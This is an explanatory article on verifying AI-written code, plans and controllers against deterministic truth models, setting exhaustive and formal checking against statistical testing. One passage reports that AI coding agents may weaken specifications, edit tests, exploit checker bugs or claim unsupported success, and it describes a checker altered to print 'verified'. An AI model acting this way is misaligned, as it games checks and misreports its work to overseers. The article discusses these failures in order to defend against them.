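# Checking AI-Generated Solutions Against a Deterministic Truth Model Over All Input Conditions

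## What does it mean to check an AI's solution against a truth model?

Checking an AI's solution against a deterministic truth model means comparing it with a fixed standard of correct behaviour, the truth model, to decide whether to accept it. The solution may be a program, a circuit, a plan or a controller. A separate program, the checker, accepts the solution only if it agrees with the truth model for every input in a stated domain. If they disagree, a good checker also returns a counterexample, which is an input on which the solution goes wrong.

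Most of the techniques are decades older than today's AI systems. They come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that mathematically proves properties of programs and circuits. AI has increased the amount of work that needs checking. Philipp (2026) observes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that coding agents now write code faster than people can review it. In that project, people review only the standard, and machines check the code against it.

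The method matters most for high-assurance systems, whose failure would be so serious that someone has to argue for their correctness, with evidence, before anyone uses them. *Formal Methods*, an explanatory page from Galois, a company that does verification work, gives the example of an airliner. A failure of the entertainment system is an inconvenience, a failure of the toilet flushing loses money and damages the airline's reputation, and a failure of the flight controls kills everyone on board. An airline might therefore want proof for the flight controls and accept weaker evidence elsewhere.

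Assurance depends on the evidence as well as on the system. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, uses a standard definition of dependability as the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. The key word is "justifiably", because flight software with no faults would still have low assurance if nobody could show that it had none.

### Generator, artefact and deployed system

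Talk of "verifying AI" often runs together three objects that the method keeps apart.

The generator is the AI system that writes the proposal. According to *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, an essay from the software-security firm Trail of Bits, running the same prompt twice will likely produce different code, and updates to the model change the results even when sampling randomness is set to zero. The method does not prove anything about the generator.

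The artefact is what the generator produced on one occasion, such as a file with forty lines of code. The file is then fixed, and forty lines of code are far easier to analyse mathematically than the neural network that wrote them. If the generator later revises the code, the result is a new artefact and needs a new check. When a language model answers users live, there is no finished artefact to check in advance, so a checker would have to examine each answer as it is produced.

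The deployed system includes the artefact, the compiler, the processor, the sensors and the rest of the software. A verdict on the artefact applies to the system only as far as those other parts behave as the check assumed. Philipp lists the components that must still be trusted, including compilers and the programs that read input files, and does not consider attacks on the hardware or the operating system.

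### The claim

What the checker has to establish fits on one line:

∀x ∈ D: A(x) ⇒ R(x, S(x))

In words, for every x in the domain D that satisfies the assumptions A, the relation R holds between x and S(x). S(x) is what the artefact S returns or does when it receives x.

D is the input domain. For a function, D may be all the numbers of a certain type. For a controller, an input is a starting state of the machine plus whatever the environment does to it afterwards.

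A holds the conditions that the artefact may assume, for instance that a length arrives in millimetres. Tan builds the same idea into a framework for engineering work, where each unit of work has a declared domain of valid inputs and every guarantee depends on the input lying inside that domain. Somebody has to establish separately that the earlier steps in the workflow deliver such inputs.

R is the truth model, written as a relation because many tasks have more than one acceptable answer. For example, a route planner may return any route that avoids the obstacles, and a square-root routine may return any number within a stated tolerance. When each input x has only one acceptable answer, T(x), the relation reduces to the equation S(x) = T(x).

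Because the claim covers every input that satisfies A, a single one that violates R refutes it, while agreement on only some of them does not prove it. The claim also holds for any artefact if A is so strict that no input satisfies it. "Verified" therefore means little unless D, A and R are stated with it.

### Three forms of truth model

A truth model can be a logical specification, a set of conditions that relate inputs to allowed outputs. In a very small example from Galois, a function in a reactor's monitoring software takes a whole-number temperature and returns true if it is below 2,200 and false otherwise. The engineer attaches a contract with two clauses. The first requires the result to be true for temperatures below 2,200, and the second requires it to be false for temperatures of 2,200 or more. A tool turns the function and the contract into a mathematical problem and tries to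 prove that each clause holds for every value it covers.

The contract here is nearly a copy of the code, which makes the exercise look circular. In larger cases the two come apart. It takes a line or two to state that a list must come back in ascending order with the same items in it, and a good deal more to sort the list quickly. (Whether 2,200 is the right limit for the reactor is a question about the specification, and the proof has no bearing on it.)

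A reference implementation is an existing program whose behaviour counts as correct. Teams use one when they translate or speed up old code, since the new version has to do what the old one did. Trail of Bits asked three leading models of late 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) to translate a C function that adds one to an integer into Python. All three returned n + 1, and none flagged that the meaning had changed. Python integers can grow without limit, but the C integer has a largest value, and adding one to that value is undefined, so the program may wrap round to a negative number, crash or do anything else.

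A checker with the C function as its truth model would find agreement at every input below the maximum. At the maximum, the C function has no defined result to compare with. Whoever sets up the check must either exclude that input through A or find out what the original developer relied on and write it into R. Trail of Bits similarly concludes that nobody can translate the function exactly without knowing what the developer intended. A reference implementation is a truth model only where its behaviour is defined, and the check treats any bug in it as correct behaviour.

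When the solution acts on the physical world, the truth model has to include a model of that world, because correct behaviour, such as an aircraft staying level or a beam ceasing to shake, depends on the controller and the machine together. In *A Synopsis of Test Results and Knowledge Gained*, Belvin, Elliott and Horta describe a 55-foot aluminium truss carrying a laser, which engineers at NASA's Langley centre used in the early 1990s to practise pointing control for future space platforms. To simulate the truss and controller together, the engineers typically used what they called a 40-mode "truth" model, where each mode is one pattern in which the structure can vibrate.

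One of their controllers was designed from a smaller model with nine modes, all below 2 hertz. On the real truss it caused an instability near 7 hertz, and the team had to disable the actuators 16.6 seconds into the run. A check against the nine-mode model, however complete, could not have found this fault, because that model does not include the 7-hertz vibration. The team had some reason to keep the quotation marks around "truth", since even the refined structural model still had considerable error in the modes that involved the laser's reflector.

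### Where the term comes from

The term "truth model" is used in navigation, control and simulation engineering, and US Air Force engineers were using it by the 1970s. Arpin (1977), in *State Noise Covariance Computation in the Kalman Filter*, a thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, explains it using the Kalman filter, a widely used algorithm that combines readings from several imperfect instruments into one estimate of position and velocity. In theory, the filter uses a full mathematical description of the vehicle and its instruments, called the truth model, which typically has 50 to 100 variables, such as position, velocity and gyroscope drift. No airborne computer of the time could run a filter of that size, so designers used smaller ones. Arpin's truth model had 52 variables, and the filters kept 16 of them. Arpin compared the candidate filters mainly by their true error, which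 could differ from each filter's own estimate of its error.

Arpin's comparison judged a simplified product against a fuller standard that never flies, which is close to the modern arrangement. But it covered only one chosen flight profile, so it could not support claims about all flights. The truth model also had known faults in how it treated altitude and vertical velocity. A contractor had corrected them, but the corrected version did not arrive in time, so Arpin judged the vertical results less strictly. A "truth" model is the standard used in a comparison, and the name does not guarantee that the model is accurate.

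Software verification researchers call a truth model a specification when it consists of logical conditions. Software testers use a broader term, oracle, for anything that can be used to determine whether an output is right for a given input. An expert who judges one answer at a time is an oracle, but no program can reason about what that expert would decide on four billion inputs. A truth model has to be definite enough for a program to reason about which outputs are right across all those inputs.

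### Why the author of the artefact need not be trustworthy

A checker is sound if it never accepts an artefact that violates the truth model. If a sound checker accepts S, then R(x, S(x)) holds for every x in D that satisfies A. This is true whether a careful engineer, a language model or a random-number generator produced S.

Tan makes this point about engineering work in general and applies it to a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing. An AI wrote a program for the spar's geometry, which could be used in the analysis only after it passed 23 deterministic checks. It passed on the first attempt, but if the checks are sound, passing on the thousandth would have established just as much.

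A sound checker never accepts incorrect work, but it may reject correct work because the proof was too hard for it or time ran out. Even a checker that rejects everything is sound, though useless. Philipp openly accepts this limitation. In that project, a verdict of "not certified" implies nothing about whether the work is correct, and wrongly rejected proofs reduce the amount of work that gets through.

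The argument also requires that whoever produces the artefact has no part in making the truth model or the checker. This is a practical concern with AI agents, which may be under pressure to obtain a pass by any means. Philipp notes that an agent can weaken the specification until it is trivial, insert a command that makes the proof tool assume a step without proof, edit the tests, exploit a bug in the checker, or report a success that no check supports. Philipp's environment therefore blocks an implementing agent's attempts to change a specification after review, within limits that the project measured.

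In the same project, AI agents also write the checkers. Before a checker is used, proof tools that the agents did not write must accept a proof that it is sound. Users must still trust those tools and the specification, because a fault in either would undermine every verdict that depends on it.

### What determinism adds

"Deterministic" describes the checker and the truth model. It means only that the check gives the same verdict whenever anyone runs it on the same artefact with the same truth model and settings. A customer or a regulator can therefore repeat the run instead of taking the developer's word for it, and any counterexample will reappear. Philipp uses repetition as a safeguard by having a separate agent rebuild everything from a clean state and rerun every check before any work is accepted.

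A repeatable verdict can still be wrong every time. A program that prints "accepted" for any input is deterministic, and Philipp's tests found something close to it, an altered checker that printed "verified" on every rejection. As Tan puts it, "repeatability is not validation". The wing spar is a subtler example. Engineers calculate the stress in such a part by dividing it into a mesh of small elements, and the same software version and inputs give the same stress figures on every run. But those figures can shift as the mesh gets finer. Tan's figures were favourable, but where the evidence that they had settled fell short of a standard set in advance, Tan withheld the pass and referred the criteria to engineering judgement.

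Trail of Bits looks for determinism in the generator instead. Its essay describes determinism as the fundamental difference between language models and compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, and pairs it with the compiler's duty to preserve meaning. Of the two, preserving meaning seems to be what matters. In the essay's own experiment, three different models gave the same translation and missed the same difference, so more consistency would not have helped. Agreement among models is also weak evidence that an answer is correct, because models can share errors. Tan cites research that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models.

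### A small example: the magnitude of a sensor reading

Suppose an AI system has written a function for control software. The function receives a sensor reading as a 32-bit signed integer and should return its magnitude, which is the reading without its sign. The code returns the negation of the reading if it is negative and the reading itself otherwise, as most programmers would write it.

A 32-bit signed integer can hold whole numbers from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1. Negating the lowest reading, −2³¹, should give 2³¹, which is one too large to fit. Suppose further that arithmetic on this machine wraps around, so that adding 1 to the largest number gives the smallest (plain C would leave this case undefined). Then negating −2³¹ gives −2³¹ again, and the function returns a negative magnitude for that input, though it is correct for every other input.

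The truth model is the absolute value in ordinary arithmetic, where integers have no size limit, capped at the largest number that fits:

T(x) = min(|x|, 2³¹ − 1)

Somebody had to choose the cap because the true magnitude of the lowest reading has no 32-bit representation, and the nearest number that fits is one too small. D is the set of all 2³² possible readings, A excludes none of them, and R is the equation S(x) = T(x). The claim to check is that the equation holds for every reading in D. It fails for one of the 4,294,967,296 readings, which tests with randomly chosen inputs would almost certainly miss.

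## How does this differ from statistical testing?

The odds of missing that one reading are easy to calculate. If a tester draws n readings uniformly at random from the 2³² possible ones, the probability that every draw misses the bad reading is

(1 − 1/2³²)ⁿ

The probability that a million random draws all miss the one bad reading is about 0.9998. A 95% chance of finding it takes about 13 billion draws, three times the size of the whole domain, because random draws often repeat readings. Testing every reading once takes 4.3 billion runs and is certain to find it.

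A competent tester would choose inputs where faults are likely. Arithmetic tends to go wrong at the ends of a range, so testers routinely use boundary-value testing, which tries the lowest value, the highest value, zero and their neighbours. Here, testing the lowest value exposes the fault. For this function, a handful of chosen tests does better than a million random ones, but only because the tester guessed correctly where the fault would be. If the code had failed only at the reading 48,611, perhaps because of a mistyped constant, every boundary test would have passed. The tester also could not have calculated anything about the other four billion readings from those passes, because chosen inputs are not a random sample. Random testing does permit such a calculation, which is the main reason for using it.

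### Two claims

An exhaustive check that succeeds establishes that no permitted input in D fails. Statistical testing supports a claim of another kind:

Pr(S fails on X) ≤ p, with confidence c

Here X is an input drawn at random from a distribution P, which describes how often each input occurs. The claim can be true even if the solution sometimes fails, as long as failures are rare under P.

When every test passes, the value of p follows from one line of algebra. If the true failure probability is p and the tests are independent, n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p for which a clean run still has a 5% chance:

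p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. A thousand trials without a failure support a failure probability below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that "95% confidence" here means only that software worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. To conclude that the software has a 95% chance of meeting the bound, an assessor also needs a view of how good it was likely to be before testing began.

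A million clean draws on the sensor function therefore support a failure probability below three in a million. That claim is true, since the actual probability is one in 4.3 billion, but the function still returns a negative magnitude for one reading. If all readings are equally likely, a controller that takes a hundred readings a second receives that reading about every sixteen months, and a fleet of a thousand such controllers receives it about twice a day.

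### A billion clean hours

The most frequently quoted requirement of this sort comes from civil aviation, which asks for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. This is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet flies so many hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, cite a calculation for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A system that just meets the requirement still has about a one-in-ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in the fleet during that time, and each airliner carries many such systems.

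The zero-failure bound has the same form for a system that runs continuously, with hours in place of trials. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per billion hours takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley centre, made the same case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also in 1993. Their example is ten times stricter, allowing a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A single copy of such a system would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing ten copies at once would cut the wait to 114,000 years, and testing ten thousand would cut it to 114 years. They thought few programmes could afford more than ten copies, because fault-tolerant flight systems are very expensive.

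They then considered ways around this, such as testing faster than real time. The amount of testing needed depends on the number of inputs, so if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing to reach the same standard. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so it would still need 1.14 million years. Accelerated testing does help with systems that rarely have to act, especially when the reliability target is lower. For the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, one target was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. By the formula above, 99% confidence in that target takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, which is a lot of work but possible.

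Another way to try to avoid this problem is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli took data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as six bugs were fixed. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms and extended it to the required level, about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The line reached that level after 23 bugs, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down because the faults that cause frequent failures surface first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In their own data from a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than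 fourfold.

The last alternative is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli report an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Rare joint failures are also nearly impossible to rule out by experiment. A pair of versions could run for a hundred years without failing together, and the voted system could still be hundreds of times less reliable than the independence formula implies. Having several language models write the versions does not obviously avoid joint failures, given the correlated errors that Tan cites.

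None of this proves that formal verification produces safer software. Butler and Finelli conceded that experiments cannot settle whether verification or voting works better at these levels of reliability, because measuring either would take the same impossible amount of testing. Anyone who prefers verification for life-critical software is therefore relying on reasoning about the software rather than on a measured failure rate.

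### What a sample depends on

Reliability engineers call P the operational profile when it describes real use. According to Littlewood and Strigini, a product's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, so the same operating system can fail at very different rates at different sites. They knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another.

When readings are uniformly distributed, the sensor function fails on average once in 4.3 billion calls. But if the sensor's driver signals a broken wire by returning the lowest value it can hold, the same function fails on every call on a machine with a broken wire. A claim about every reading in D does not depend on how often each reading occurs, so it still holds under a new profile unless that profile includes inputs outside D.

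If an attacker can choose a program's inputs, the profile is irrelevant, because it only describes how likely each input is under normal use. One failing input among 2¹²⁸ is enough for an attack if the attacker can find it. A similar problem can arise when the program is written, because a generator that has seen the test inputs may fit the program to them.

Independence between tests is harder to judge. Salako and Zhao use a model with two parameters, the probability x of failure on any one demand and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent and the probability of passing all n is (1 − x)ⁿ, as before. If λ equals 1, every test repeats the first outcome, so the probability of passing them all is 1 − x, however many there are. Software that fails on one demand in 10,000 would then have a 0.9999 probability of passing all its tests, whether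 there were ten or ten million. Real testing can come close to this if all the tests happen to be easy, or if a faulty oracle misses the failures.

If assessors doubt that tests are independent, a long run of passed tests can lower their confidence in the software. Salako and Zhao considered assessors who thought the tests were probably independent but gave a 5% chance to positive correlation. On the most cautious reading of that belief, confidence rose with the first passed tests, peaked, then fell towards zero as more tests passed. Software with any failure rate above zero should eventually fail, so a long enough run without failures starts to look more like a defect in the testing than like good software.

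### Prior evidence and the probability of perfection

The later answers to the 1993 papers mostly use Bayesian methods, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it on the test results. Littlewood and Strigini had already shown what this gives to someone with no prior evidence at all. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

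t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of running for another thousand without one. An assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe the system has that chance before testing begins.

The amount of testing required also depends heavily on the choice of prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, compared a flat prior, which treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, with a cautious alternative. The cautious assessor keeps only the share of belief that the flat prior gives to each of three ranges of failure probability, and assumes the worst case for the software within each range. To support a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands, an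 assessor using the flat prior needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. For that claim and two similar ones, the cautious assessor needs between about 39,000 and 52,000. The flat prior requires fewer mostly because of how it spreads belief within each range, which no evidence supported.

A more promising kind of prior evidence concerns the chance that the software has no faults at all. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini observe that finding bugs and proving their absence is evidence for this chance, which they call the probability of perfection, rather than direct evidence for any particular small failure rate. A successful exhaustive check can therefore be used as evidence in a statistical argument, because it is a reason to think that the failure rate is exactly zero.

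The arithmetic changes a good deal once zero is a serious possibility. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the software is perfect and has no idea how bad it might be otherwise. Let u be the probability that an imperfect version survives n demands, with the demands independent. After n clean demands, the probability of surviving n more is

(0.9 + 0.1u²) / (0.9 + 0.1u)

The worst case is u ≈ 0.49, where the result is still about 0.97, compared with 0.5 for the assessor who began with no evidence. This holds for any n. (The expression is a special case of the formulas that Salako and Muhammad derive.) But a single failure reduces the guaranteed probability to zero, because it rules out perfection and the assessor said nothing about how bad an imperfect version might be.

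Allowing for the possibility that the software is fault-free also helps when tests are correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that an assessor who does this becomes more confident as the number of clean runs grows, because fault-free software would pass any number of tests.

The weak point is the 90% figure, which somebody has to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Without such data, the figure is a judgement about the checker, the truth model and everything else the proof relies on.

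### Test suites for AI-written code

Developers and researchers mostly judge AI-written programs by running a test suite, which can be tiny. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) counts an average of 7.7 test inputs per task in OpenAI's HumanEval and 3 in Google's MBPP, two popular benchmarks of short Python tasks. If the inputs were drawn at random, eight passes would support a failure probability below about 31% at 95% confidence, and three passes one below about 63%. People wrote the tests by hand, so they may be better or worse than random ones, but the calculation gives an idea of how little so few tests can establish.

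EvalPlus, a 2023 project, aimed to make such evaluations more rigorous by generating many more inputs. According to Valentin and colleagues, a language model first generates some typical inputs, and a program then mutates them without changing their types, for instance by changing a number or shuffling a list. The benchmark's reference solution supplies the right answers, so it is a truth model in the sense used here, but EvalPlus runs it on only a sample of the domain.

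Valentin and colleagues saw a possible bias in the first step, since a model's code might look better on inputs that the same model proposed. In their experiments, they started from the benchmarks' existing inputs and generated 1,000 per task. However, more inputs cannot fix a test suite that judges correctness by the wrong standard. Valentin and colleagues list ambiguous task descriptions and incorrect reference solutions among the threats to their results, and either can make a suite reject a program that does what the user wanted.

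### Estimating correctness without an oracle

Outside benchmarks there is often no reference solution at all. Valentin and colleagues propose to use disagreement instead. They ask a model for several programs for the same task and run them on the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs, at least one of them is wrong. Write I for the probability that two randomly generated programs disagree on a random input, and E for the probability that one such program is wrong. Two programs can disagree only if the first is wrong or the second is, and each of these has probability E, so

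I ≤ 2E

Any disagreement therefore proves that the model sometimes gets the task wrong. A run without disagreement supports an upper limit on I, calculated with the zero-failure formula, but not on E. The inequality only bounds E from below, and all the programs may share the same mistake.

The experiments covered sixteen models, none newer than mid-2025, with ten programs per task. Disagreement among the programs revealed about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. Where the programs all agreed, the average error was still 19% for MBPP and 5% for HumanEval, compared with 30% and 11% over all tasks. In a separate test with GPT-4o on MBPP, going from 10 programs to 50 raised the detection rate from 72% to 81%, while going from 100 test inputs to 10,000 raised it only from 68% to 74%. The method seems useful for ranking models and picking out suspect tasks, but it is much weaker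 as a reason to accept a particular program.

The argument also works only if each input has one right answer. Two correct route planners may return different routes, so a disagreement between them would not show that either is wrong.

Valentin and colleagues justify the statistical approach partly by Rice's theorem, a result in computability theory which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether that program is correct on all inputs. The theorem doesn't rule out deciding this for particular programs, such as the sensor function, which has a finite domain.

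### Sound bounds on a language model's output

A sound calculation is possible even for the generator, if the question is narrow enough. For a fixed prompt, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. In principle, one could add up the probabilities of all the responses with some property, such as containing no private email address, but there are far too many responses to do this in full.

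*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that adds up the probabilities of the responses it has checked and tracks how much probability remains unexplored. It builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and a deterministic oracle checks each completed response. Suppose the acceptable responses so far add up to 0.62 and the unacceptable ones to 0.25, leaving 0.13 unexplored. The true probability of an acceptable response then lies between 0.62 and 0.75. The interval narrows as the program continues, and it contains the true probability whenever the program stops.

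Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples complete responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. They called a prompt risky if its probability of an acceptable response was below 0.9. In a test of toxic language with the model Llama 3.3 70B, BEAVER classified 280 of 300 prompts and the sampler classified 34. The sampler has to generate a whole response every time, and a repeated response adds nothing to its total. The gap was much smaller for insecure code, where BEAVER identified about 1.2 times as many risky prompts as the sampler.

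The method needs access to the model's probabilities, and its bounds apply to only one way of sampling from them. The responses were at most 16 or 32 tokens long. For toxicity, the oracle was itself a trained classifier, so the bounds concern what that classifier would flag. Claims about many prompts are still statistical. Wadhwa and colleagues used a random sample of 300 to conclude, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in their privacy test are risky for each of the five models.

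### Where testing is the only option, or the better one

Wadhwa and colleagues note that a property such as harmfulness has no complete formal specification. The same is true of much open-ended text. For example, the conditions for a fair summary are hard to write down. In perception, no formula over pixel values defines a pedestrian, so people label images one at a time. When there is an oracle for single cases but no truth model for the whole domain, testers can only sample cases and estimate an error rate. That estimate depends on assumptions about the profile and the independence of the tests.

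Testing also has the advantage over proof that it can run the real system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, which may not match the world, as happened with the nine-mode model of the NASA truss. A test run on a simulator loses some of this advantage. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that cheap computing had made very long simulated test runs feasible, and that the main doubts were now about whether the test equipment and the oracle could be trusted.

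Safety standards therefore still include statistical testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. If software handles three thousand demands without a failure, and the demands are drawn independently from the right operational profile, the result supports a claim of at most about one failure per thousand demands. This is much weaker than a claim of one in a billion, but if the tests ran on the finished machine, it covers the compiler, the processor and the wiring as well as the code.

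## What can "all possible conditions" realistically mean?

"All possible conditions" always refers to some set of conditions, even if nobody has written it down. For the sensor function, the set was every reading that fits in 32 bits. Galois describes formal verification as testing over "infinite scenarios", which is accurate if the scenarios belong to a defined infinite set. For example, a proof can cover the infinitely many real numbers between 0 and 1 without applying to 1.5.

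Even a domain that looks obvious can leave out a condition that affects the result. RLibm, a project at Rutgers University, builds functions such as logarithms that return correctly rounded results, meaning the exact answer rounded once. *RLibm-MultiRound* (Park, Kim and Nagarakatte, 2025) explains that the project's earlier functions guaranteed this for every 32-bit input, but only while the processor was rounding to the nearest value. An application might have chosen one of the other three standard rounding modes, so the earlier library had to switch to round-to-nearest and then restore the original mode on each call. The new version is correct in all four modes. A list of the function's inputs would have missed the rounding mode because it is not one of the function's arguments.

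### What the domain can range over

Input values are the most familiar part of a domain, but it also includes input length and, for many programs, internal state. A function that accepts text may receive no characters or ten million, and the length has no upper bound unless somebody sets one. A function that averages the last ten 32-bit readings depends on 320 bits of data, even though each call supplies only 32.

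When several parts of a program run at once, the order of their steps matters too. *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* (Eisele, 2026) describes an inventory program with one item in stock and two callers trying to reserve it. For each caller, the program checks that the stock is above zero and then subtracts one. If both callers check before either subtracts, both succeed and the stock falls to −1. These four steps can run in six possible orders, and four of them cause this error. Ordinary tests may seldom hit a bad ordering, so Eisele added code that holds both callers after the check, which makes the bug appear on every run. The number of orderings grows quickly in larger programs. Two threads with ten steps each have 184,756, and three such threads have about 5.6 trillion.

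Hardware can fail as well. Thirty components that each either work or fail give about a billion combinations. If engineers claim only that the system survives up to two failures, they have 466 combinations to check. The moment of failure may also matter. Timing may matter even when nothing has failed, because a braking command can have the right value but arrive half a second too late. For a machine that acts on the world, the domain also includes physical conditions such as wind, friction and temperature.

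Claims of complete coverage differ in scope. The strongest covers inputs of any size. Weaker claims cover every input up to a bound, every reachable state of a finite model, every point in a continuous range of operating conditions, or every combination of values for any t parameters, where t is small. This ranking is rough, because a complete check of a finite model of a whole machine may be worth more than a proof about unlimited inputs to one function inside it.

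### Inputs of any size

A proof can show that a sorting program works on lists of every length, although nobody could test them all. Such proofs usually rely on invariants, which are conditions that every step preserves. But a proof holds only under its assumptions, and it may assume integers of unlimited size and unlimited memory, which no real machine has. It also doesn't cover running time unless the specification includes it, so a program proven to sort any list might still be too slow to use on long ones.

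Rice's theorem limits how far anyone can automate proofs that a program is correct, because it rules out any algorithm that decides correctness for every program. For example, no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it returns the square of every number it receives. The same limit applies to any property that depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

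Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program squares its input. For any program P and input i, we can write a new program that receives a number n, runs P on i, and then returns n × n. The new program squares its input if P finishes on i, and never returns anything if P runs forever. We could therefore use the checker to find out whether P ever finishes on i. Mathematicians have known since Alan Turing's work in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide this for all programs and inputs, so the checker cannot exist.

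The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs, and a checker that decides many cases and leaves the rest undecided. A checker can also accept only programs that come with their own proofs or are written in a restricted language that makes proofs easy. This may be less of a burden for an AI generator than for a human programmer, because the generator only has to try again when a program is rejected.

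Still, no one has yet been able to verify some very short programs for every input. One such program takes an even number above 2 and searches for two primes that add up to it. It succeeds on every input only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since 1742. If the number has an upper limit, there are finitely many cases, and a computer can check each one.

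### Inputs up to a bound

Each extra bit of input doubles the work of trying every case, so the number of bits limits how much a computer can check this way.

| What the program receives | Bits | Time at a billion checks a second |
|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit reading | 32 | about 4 seconds |
| Six 8-bit characters | 48 | about 3 days |
| Two 32-bit readings | 64 | about 585 years |
| Four 32-bit readings | 128 | about 10²² years |

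A million machines would check the 64-bit case in about five hours, but adding a third reading would increase the time to 2.5 million years.

A billion checks a second is also optimistic for most software. The Rust programming language has a test that tries every 32-bit pattern of a floating-point number, the format computers use for fractions. The test takes about an hour, which works out to 1.2 million checks a second, and Rust's developers describe testing every pattern as infeasible for larger formats. At that rate, checking every 64-bit pattern would take about 490,000 years.

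At 32 bits, however, enumerating every input is practical. For each input, RLibm's software works out the range of 64-bit results that round to the right answer. It then looks for a polynomial whose results fall within these ranges for all inputs. Park and colleagues can therefore state a guarantee for all inputs without arguing that some inputs represent the others.

A bounded check leaves out inputs above the bound, where a program may behave differently. Many sorting routines use one method for short lists and another for long ones, so a check of every list up to length ten may never reach the second method. The bound is therefore more useful if it comes from the system's real limits, such as the longest message a network will deliver, than if it is the largest size the checker could finish.

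### Reachable states of a finite model

Controllers and operating systems run indefinitely, so they have no final output to compare with a right answer. *Model Checking*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, describes a method for such systems. An engineer describes the system as a finite set of states with the permitted steps between them. A program called a model checker then works out whether the system can ever reach a forbidden state. If it can, the checker usually returns the steps that lead there.

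A crossing with four traffic lights, each red, amber or green, has 3⁴ = 81 combinations of colours. A correct controller reaches only a few of them. The check has to establish that the controller cannot reach any combination with conflicting greens, because dangerous states do no harm if they are unreachable.

Covering all conditions is difficult because combining components multiplies their states. If n components have m states each, the whole can have mⁿ. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion joint states, and adding an eleventh raises that to a hundred billion. Data has the same effect, since an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ states. Researchers call this state explosion, and Clarke and colleagues note that it is unavoidable in the worst case. Tripakis (2019), in *State explosion*, compares ten flip-flops, circuit elements that store one bit each, with the fastest cache in one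 core of an Intel Core i7 processor, which holds 64 kilobytes. The flip-flops have 1,024 joint states. The number of possible cache contents has more than 150,000 digits.

Emerson wrote around 2008 that listing states one by one might be adequate for systems with a million states. Today's computers can list far more, but adding a few components to a system can offset that gain. Engineers therefore simplify the model or use methods that handle large sets of states together.

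A check of the inventory model with two callers and one item covers every ordering of their steps, but not what happens with a third caller. Clarke and colleagues point out that a result for one fixed size often implies the result for all sizes, though someone has to prove this for the case at hand. The check also misses any detail the engineer left out of the model. Eisele notes that people still have to review whether the model matches the Java code.

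### Points in a continuous range

A continuous range contains infinitely many points, so a checker that runs individual cases can test only some of them. Engineers often test the points of a regular grid. Correct results at those points don't prove that the results in between are correct, but they can if there is also a known limit on how quickly the result can change.

Let m(x) be a measure of safety at point x, for instance the distance by which a robot that starts at x misses a wall. The robot is safe if m(x) ≥ 0. Suppose that moving x by some distance never changes m by more than L times that distance (mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant). Suppose also that the grid divides the range into square cells of side h, or their equivalent in d dimensions. The diagonal of a cell has length h√d, and no point in the cell is further than half of that from the nearest corner, g. It follows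 that

m(x) ≥ m(g) − L·h·√d/2

If m is at least L·h·√d/2 at every grid point, it is therefore at least zero everywhere in the range.

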